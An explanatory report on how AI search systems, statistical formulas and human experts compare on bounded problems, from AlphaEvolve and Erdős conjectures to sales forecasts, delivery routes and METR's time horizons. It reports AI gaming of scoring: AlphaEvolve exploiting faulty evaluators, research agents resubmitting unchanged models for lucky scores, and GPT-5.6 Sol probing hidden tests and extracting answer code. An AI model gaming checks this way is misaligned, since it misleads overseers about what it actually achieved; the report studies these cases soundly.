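FunSearch changes one function of 10 to 20 lines and needs millions of calls to a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of calls, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information. But the strongest model isn't always the best choice. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record for a few dollars with a cheap model. It needed about twice as many calls as a model priced 15 to 30 times higher. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found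 the most elaborate solutions. Runs that combined cheap and expensive models sometimes did better than runs with only the expensive model, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

### Human designs with evolved scores

Hash Code was a Google contest in which teams of two to four people had four hours to solve an NP-hard problem. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024), Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues tested FunSearch on all eight of the contest's online qualification rounds, held from 2015 to 2022. For each round they wrote a program they call a backbone, usually about 200 lines long, that read the input, built a solution with a greedy algorithm, and calculated the points. FunSearch changed only the function that the greedy algorithm used to rate its next choice.

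In the 2018 round, teams had to assign rides to a fleet of self-driving cars. The first version of the function gave each free car the first ride on the list that it could complete, which earned 3.5 million points on one of the inputs. Within two hours, FunSearch found a function that chose the ride the car could start soonest, which earned 11.7 million. A much longer search produced a formula full of odd constants that earned 12.3 million. One line of that formula should add 2,000 to a ride's rating but does nothing, because the model wrote a comparison instead of an addition. The line stayed in because the evaluator measured only points.

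The backbones alone never reached the top 1% of teams, but with FunSearch they reached it in every round and beat the best team in five of the eight. Two hours of search would have been enough to qualify for the final in six of the rounds, and would have left a real team two hours to write the backbone.

Veličković and colleagues had some advantages over the original teams. They could revise a backbone after seeing FunSearch's results with it, and the language model's training data may have included old Hash Code solutions. To address the latter, they tried an AtCoder problem from after the model's release, and FunSearch again steadily improved the starting function on practice inputs. Hash Code also suited the method because teams received the actual inputs in advance. A formula could succeed there by fitting a single list of rides, whereas a taxi company would need one that also works for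 future rides.

The researchers say they could not have beaten the top teams without the AI. FunSearch also can't run without a human-written backbone, so the results show what people and the model achieved together, not what the model would have achieved alone.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The goal in most of them is to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, so a program can score the candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. Preparing a problem took a few hours at most. The table lists some of the improvements.

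| Problem | Better is | Best result before | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| First autocorrelation constant | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation constant | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

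A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences between 0, 1, 4 and 6 include every number from 1 to 6. The aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. This ratio is 4²/6 ≈ 2.667 for the example above. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers with n = 6,166.

AlphaEvolve beat this record only after the researchers showed it code for a known way of building such sets. For the first autocorrelation constant, they told it about an efficient search method that mathematicians had already used. For the second, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962, and two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. Georgiev and colleagues restarted their experiment, and after a few hours AlphaEvolve also began to use gradients and eventually reached 0.961.

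A small hint could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, the researchers wanted the smallest set of points in a finite plane of q² points that satisfies a certain condition about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found a set with only about q log q fewer points than the whole plane. When the researchers told it that a reduction of about q√q was possible, but not how to achieve it, it soon came close and later succeeded. For an unsolved problem, nobody can give such a hint with confidence.

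Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert in the problem than with one who wasn't. It also needed a score that improves gradually, so that the search could build on small gains. In one geometry problem, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked faster and better than the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch each other. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that people haven't had the time to try, and probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight. They also accept that experts using older computational methods could have matched some of the improvements.

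AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty evaluators, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. In the first problem the researchers tried, the evaluator had to estimate the area under a curve from a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular curve for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. Other evaluators were supposed to check a condition everywhere but checked it only at certain points, and AlphaEvolve produced solutions that violated it between those points. The researchers suggest restricting the first problem to curves made of flat steps, for which a computer can calculate the area exactly.

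A formal proof is a more reliable safeguard. For another problem about points and lines, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, and a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

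### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

AlphaEvolve's method works only when a solution is an object that a program can score. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and checking ordinary written proofs takes a lot of work. In one project, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions. The proof assistant Lean makes automatic scoring possible for many of these problems.

AI companies announced several solutions to open problems in 2026. Tao complained that such evidence rarely comes from controlled conditions, since companies announce their successes but not their failures. People can also mistake old results for new ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

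Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit publication in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It had one attempt, 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had no internet access or human help, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers.

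The checker guarded against the tricks that had worked against AlphaEvolve's evaluators, as well as some others. It rejected any submission that proved a slightly different statement, redefined a term or assumed what it was supposed to prove. Lean can't determine whether a formal statement matches the question Erdős asked, so Bloom reviewed the statements the team had translated with AI. Most of the other statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind.

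Of the five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. It solved a third in the same run for $405, but the researchers did not count it because they had to guess the model's prices and had set its spending limit too high. Running all 68 problems at the full budget would cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each counted solution when the failures are included.

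The uncounted solution concerned a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Each of the 16 ways to select some of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 (including selecting none) gives a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16, or 50%, for the first set and 7/16, or about 44%, for the second. Before 2026, the best construction for large sets had brought the fraction down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as close to zero as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

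Further attempts with larger budgets raised the number of solutions to five and the total cost to more than $220,000. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon" in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This count includes every solution that Epoch AI knows of, with or without AI and at any cost, so it can't be compared with the two solved under the fixed budget. Even so, it shows that the 3% score in early September did not indicate what AI systems would achieve with more resources.

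The requirement to use Lean may also make the models look weaker than they are. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures that year with an 18-page argument, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

These results do not compare people and machines under equal conditions. The problems were on the list because people had failed to solve them, often after decades of work, so the models could only match or outdo people. A fair comparison would need problems that are new to both.

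### What people still supplied

| Work | Problem | Scorer | Starting design | Choice of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder contests | Organisers | Organisers | Developers built the agent; Sakana AI also supplied knowledge of the field | The agent submitted its own programs |
| Hash Code | Google | Google's rule, coded by the researchers | Researchers wrote the backbone | The score, though researchers sometimes revised the backbone |
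| The 67 problems | Mathematicians | Researchers | A simple program, often with expert hints | Researchers interpreted the solutions and sometimes simplified them |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Erdős and others; Bloom selected them | Lean, with statements that people had approved | Epoch AI's tools and library of papers | Lean for correctness, mathematicians for importance |

In the AtCoder contests, human and machine entrants received the same problem and scorer. The contests therefore fairly test who writes the better program, but like the route and knapsack puzzles, they do not test who formulates problems better. Nothing in the results suggests that people would keep an advantage if the organisers chose a harder problem of the same kind.

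People contributed more to the mathematical work, and sometimes they improved on what the machine had found. In another problem about lines, this one in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction built from surfaces so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse it. The researchers used simpler surfaces, added an argument based on probability and obtained a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. They describe AlphaEvolve's version as a great starting point for human intuition.

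The choice of problem also affects how much a solution is worth. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure questions with straightforward answers, which mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website listed them. A checker would accept those proofs as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it.

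## Workplace records: experts against formulas and planning software

Programming contests give every entrant the same problem and the same scorer, but an expert at work may have information that the model lacks, such as a customer's plans or a street where nobody can park. Researchers have compared experts with formulas at work since before 1954. They have mostly studied predictions, such as what grades a student will get or whether a firm will go bankrupt, because they can eventually check these against the outcome.

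### Predicting from the same facts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons between clinicians and formulas. A clinician reads a person's file and predicts what will happen to that person, while a formula adds up weighted facts from the file. The formulas usually did better. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 later studies favoured the clinician.

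The 2000 meta-analysis behind that figure, by William Grove and colleagues, is slightly less one-sided. Depending on the method of counting, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. On the count most favourable to formulas, they did better than clinicians in 64 studies, about the same in 64 and worse in 8. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, so a formula typically matches clinicians or does modestly better.

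In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) showed that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Task | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
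| 29 psychologists tell neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 Illinois students predict other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon students predict the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The "random" weights had the right sign but a random size, and their figures are averages over 10,000 sets. No student judge beat equal weights. Five of the 29 psychologists did, but none beat the fitted formula.

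### Why a rough formula wins

The third column holds the strangest result. A formula that only imitates a judge predicts better than the judge does. To see how this can happen, let J be a judge's ratings, m the closest imitation of them by a fixed weighting of the cues, and e whatever is left over. Then

r(J, outcome) = R × r(m, outcome) + √(1 − R²) × r(e, outcome),

where r is a correlation and R is the correlation between J and m. If the judge weighs the same cues differently on Monday and on Friday, e is mostly noise and the last term is close to zero. The judge's correlation with the outcome is then only R times that of the imitation. At Illinois, the judges' 0.33 was about two thirds of their imitations' 0.50. The remainder could also contain real insight that a fixed weighting misses, but in these studies there was too little of it to make up for the noise.

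Consistency explains only part of the results in the table. Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from the judges, so the judges' weights can't have contained much beyond the right signs. The exact weights matter little when all the cues are related to the outcome in the same direction. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of (2 + 2)/5 = 0.80, although they give more weight to different cues.

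Equal weights also require no data, which was the advantage of equal division in share portfolios. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 cues, or 78 patients per cue, and the fitted weights did much better. The grades study had only nine students per cue, and equal weights did slightly better.

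Experts still have to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In one study, doctors graded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' gradings of the features did. Dawes concludes that people are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

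He knew of one published exception to the rule that formulas imitating judges outperform them. In that study, 43 bank loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and had to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for the formulas that imitated them. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

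### The broken leg

Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same facts. At work, however, experts usually know things the formula doesn't include. Meehl himself described an exception in which a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare in the formula's data to have a weight, even though this one will keep him at home.

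The difficulty is recognising a broken leg. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right on 80 evenings out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of its predictions. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct answer, so the expert improves on the formula only if more than five of the ten were mistakes. If he chooses the ten at random, he will on average correct two and spoil eight, and accuracy will fall from 80% to 74%.

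Doctors making a diagnosis can usually examine and question the patient, so they can draw on facts that a formula leaves out. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that clinical prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually, whichever method missed fewer cases also raised more false alarms. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more people than the doctors did. The review covered few studies, but it suggests that Meehl's result is weaker where the expert has more information than the formula uses.

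People may also abandon a good formula because its mistakes are easy to see. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because the formula made obvious errors, although Dawes had never heard of a clinician who did better.

### Sales forecasts that planners change

Companies that sell thousands of products usually use software to forecast demand from past sales. Planners then meet and change some of the forecasts. A planner who knows about next month's promotion has found a "broken leg", a relevant fact that is missing from the past sales data. Companies record both forecasts, so researchers can check how often planners find a real one.

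*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four companies. At three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

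An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer's planners changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. In the table, a "small" change is one smaller than the median change in the same direction.

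| Company and direction of change | Median error of the software | Median error after the change | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, down | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, up | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, down | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

Small upward changes at the retailer were right less than half the time. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large changes only when they trust their information, which would explain why large changes were right more often. Small changes may be mere tinkering. In laboratory experiments, people adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information, partly because they see patterns in noise.

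A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the software forecasts 100 units and customers buy 120, any increase of less than 40 improves the forecast, but an increase of 50 makes it worse. At both kinds of company, about a third of the upward changes were in the right direction but too large. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29.1% to 39.6%, even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values. Evidently, a few huge overestimates outweighed many small improvements.

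Optimism is the most likely explanation. It is less likely that planners raised forecasts deliberately to avoid running out of stock, because the forecasters interviewed said accuracy was one of their objectives, and stock systems assume that forecasts are unbiased, which makes inflating them a costly precaution. Planners also weren't simply expecting the right event a month too early. At the manufacturers, 33.0% of the changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were wrong too, compared with 31.6% of all changes.

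The retailer's software was a weak benchmark. Repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the planners, whether or not the planners had changed the software's forecast. When the retailer's planners improved a forecast by lowering it, they may just have noticed that the software's forecasts were too high, without knowing anything special about the product. The manufacturers' results are better evidence that planners knew something about the products, since repeating the previous month's sales would have given larger median errors than the planners' forecasts.

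Planners do spot exceptions that justify overriding the software's forecast, but they also report many that aren't real, especially when the news is good. A company could reasonably ban small changes to the forecasts and require a written reason for large upward ones.

### Drivers who leave the computed route

A driver may have a different goal from the one a routing program is designed to meet, whereas planners and forecasting software are both meant to get the same number right. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released records of routes that experienced drivers had taken and invited researchers to predict the order in which drivers would visit a new set of stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model.

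Amazon set the challenge because drivers often depart from the routes its software computes. According to its announcement, quoted in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) adds narrow streets and petrol stations to the list.

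The van with ten addresses shows how a longer route can be better. At an average of 30 km/h, the solver's 80 km route takes 160 minutes of driving and the driver's 84 km route takes 168. Suppose the shorter route reaches two shops at their busiest hour, and the driver spends seven minutes looking for parking at each. It then takes 174 minutes, six more than the longer route. The solver's proof that 80 km is the shortest distance is still correct, but the company used distance as a proxy for time. A longer route can also be better when delivery times are restricted, for example if a customer at the far end of town accepts parcels only before ten o'clock.

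In Amazon's data, delivery times explained little about the routes, and zones mattered far more. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that the recorded routes differ systematically from the fastest ones because drivers group the stops in each zone together and visit the zones in an orderly sequence.

This need not add much travel. In one example from *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), Amazon's route required 177 minutes of travel, the fastest route a solver found required 172, and a third route that closely resembled Amazon's required 174.5. One example isn't enough to estimate the average difference, but trouble parking at a single stop could take longer than the five minutes the fastest route saved.

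Drivers give sensible reasons for departing from the software's routes, and the software's objective certainly left things out, but the data can't show how often a departure saved time. Amazon did not release the computed routes, so outsiders can't tell which parts of a recorded route were the driver's idea. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* suggests that the overall pattern probably came from Amazon's algorithms and that drivers made local changes. The software may therefore be partly responsible for the orderly zones.

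Habit may also play a part. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites evidence that drivers tend to follow routes they use often, which are not necessarily shorter or faster. It attributes this mainly to their knowledge of traffic, parking and fuel stations. The challenge could not test that explanation, because it scored teams on how closely their predictions matched what drivers had done, so a program that copied a driver's bad habits would have scored well.

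Some of what drivers know can be added to the software. The 2026 framework learns rules about zones from past routes, and it predicted new routes better than models that learned only the travel costs between pairs of places. A company could also measure parking times and include them in the objective. Roadworks that started this morning are harder to include, so a driver who knows about them has information the software lacks, like the person who knows about the professor's broken leg.

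### People and machines deciding together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, although a combination should beat both if they know different things. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the averages describe AI systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, a human partner becomes more likely to lower the result as the machine improves.

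In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) gave 1,408 people ten knapsack problems each, along with suggestions from machine-learning models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the suggested one, even though the two values were easy to compare. Paying them for better results made no measurable difference.

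Such mistakes can spread when a company trains its next model on its employees' decisions. If each new model learns to copy perfectly what people submitted after seeing the previous model's suggestions, its own suggestions will be worth as much, on average, as those submissions. The process repeats until people no longer improve on the model's suggestions on average. Sühr and colleagues estimate from their data that this would happen when the suggestions average about 92% of the best possible value.

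A company with a real knapsack problem would run a solver and find the best answer. But a hospital that trains a model on its doctors' diagnoses has no solver to check them against, so once the model and the doctors agree, the hospital can't tell whether they are right or have merely stopped improving.

People may also reject a machine's plan because they can't see why it works. Packing problems often have several optimal solutions, so a solver can choose among them without making the plan worse. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good packings of seven to nine items in four to six bins, and asked which in each pair was easier to understand. People preferred packings close to what a greedy method would produce, with the largest items going into the largest bins first. They also preferred bins with simple contents and displays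 that listed bins and items in order of size.

Each effect was modest. A typical difference on one of these features lowered people's chance of choosing the more complicated packing from about 45% to between 36 and 39%. Together, the features explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. Sorting the display had the largest effect, and it doesn't require a different solution.

Pegler and colleagues asked only what people found easy to understand. They did not test whether people would accept a plan or how much value they would give up for a clearer one. These questions could matter because a solver is most useful when the best plan differs from the greedy one, as it did in the earlier knapsack example. If people find greedy-looking plans easier to follow, they may have the most trouble with the plans that improve most on what they would have chosen themselves.

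### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sales forecasts are unusual because one sales figure can be used to score both the software and the planner. When a driver chooses a route, nobody learns how long the other route would have taken that day. The sales comparison is still only approximately fair, because a planner's high forecast can lead the company to stock or advertise more, which can raise the sales used to score the forecasts.

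Experts also choose when to intervene, so comparing the cases they changed with those they left alone can make them look worse than they are. At the manufacturers, planners adjusted forecasts for products that the software forecast badly. They reduced the median error from just over 20% to 17.6% for the forecasts they raised and 15.7% for those they lowered. The forecasts they left alone had a median error of 13.6%. The same comparison could make drivers look bad if they leave the computed route mostly on difficult days.

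Selection can also distort comparisons between experts and formulas. Dawes reports that an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students at the University of Oregon correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. But the committee had chosen these students, so most of the applicants it thought weak were missing from the data.

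Suppose a committee admits the top 10% of applicants by its own ratings, which have a correlation of 0.5 with later success among all applicants. If ratings and success are both normally distributed, the correlation among those admitted is about 0.23. The formula's correlation falls less because nobody used the formula to choose the students. The committee's figure also came from just 23 students, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.48 probably overstates the formula's advantage. The Illinois comparison avoids the selection problem because its judges had not selected the students whose grades they predicted.

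Selection can also make experts' judgement look better than it is. An admissions officer sees the students he chose do well and credits his own judgement, though the teaching may explain much of their success. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and gets a small tip. Formulas can cause the same problem once people act on them. A bank that refuses a loan because of a low score may help cause the bankruptcy that the score predicted.

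## Tests of AI agents on loosely specified work

Some employees get a vague request and must work out what to do and when the result is good enough, whereas a sales planner knows what to forecast and a driver knows which parcels to deliver. AI agents, which are language models that act in steps by using tools and reading the results, can now attempt loosely specified work. Researchers have tested them on tasks that lack some of what a bounded problem supplies, such as rules, a score or quick feedback.

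### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small video games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough for the player to discover how the game works. Pressing keys at random almost never completes a later level.

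The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

where h/a counts as at most 1.15. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that completes only the first three levels, each with twice as many actions as a person, therefore scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10% for the game.

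When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. An AI would get about the same score by matching people on the first level of four games and failing everything else in the 55 games set aside for testing commercial models. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

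In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on those 55 games with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

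OpenAI had explained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. In long games it also lost access to its earliest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games. For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the harness that preserved its context.

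TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them alike. The other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People were much cheaper, though. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

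A harness can also contain human help. ARC Prize hired researchers who studied three of the games and then built harnesses. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about games, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't reflect this kind of help.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write code, and Astra built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. In effect, it turned an unclear problem into a bounded one, then searched for a solution.

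That was possible because the games had fixed rules and signalled when Astra had completed a level. ARC Prize stresses that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. But it had also expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and Astra succeeded without needing more.

### Research tasks with a score

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven automatically scored problems in machine-learning engineering. AI agents tried ideas much faster than human experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

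People have since lost that advantage on several tasks that a computer can score, as they did in AtCoder's contests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists recent tests in which agents beat experts, for example at improving the training of a small language model.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a large test of this kind at Anthropic. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

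For each fault, three to five tests measured the improvement. On each test, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved,

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result),

where 1 is a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving one test and neglecting the rest. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

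For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent's language model cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents, however. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' top method was the best of about 150 scored methods. Choosing the highest of so many scores also tends to overstate how good the method is, an effect called the optimiser's curse. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model, so the agents had only a low score to beat on those faults. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct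 comparison. The agents' improvements were real, though, since for all ten faults the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

In another part of the experiment, 30 new runs each started from one of the human ideas, while in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did equally well. Agents apparently didn't need an experienced person to choose the approach, at least after people had chosen the faults, the tests and the rules.

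The agents also tried to cheat, though not often. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR also summarises an agent's ability as a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent completes half the time. It is not the length of time for which the agent can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

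1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, using the geometric mean, and estimates the length of tasks for which it lacks reliable times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve can be written as

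P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

where t is the human time, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. If H is eight hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a task of eight hours and an 80% chance on one of two hours. These are averages over different tasks. On tasks of around two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

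*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but by May it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

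So few tasks are informative that the result depends heavily on how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its model had cut recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was harder to measure because the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. It slipped code into practice submissions to find out about hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

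An agent that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do so without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Ignoring the attempt removes the data for several of the long tasks that METR needs most. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

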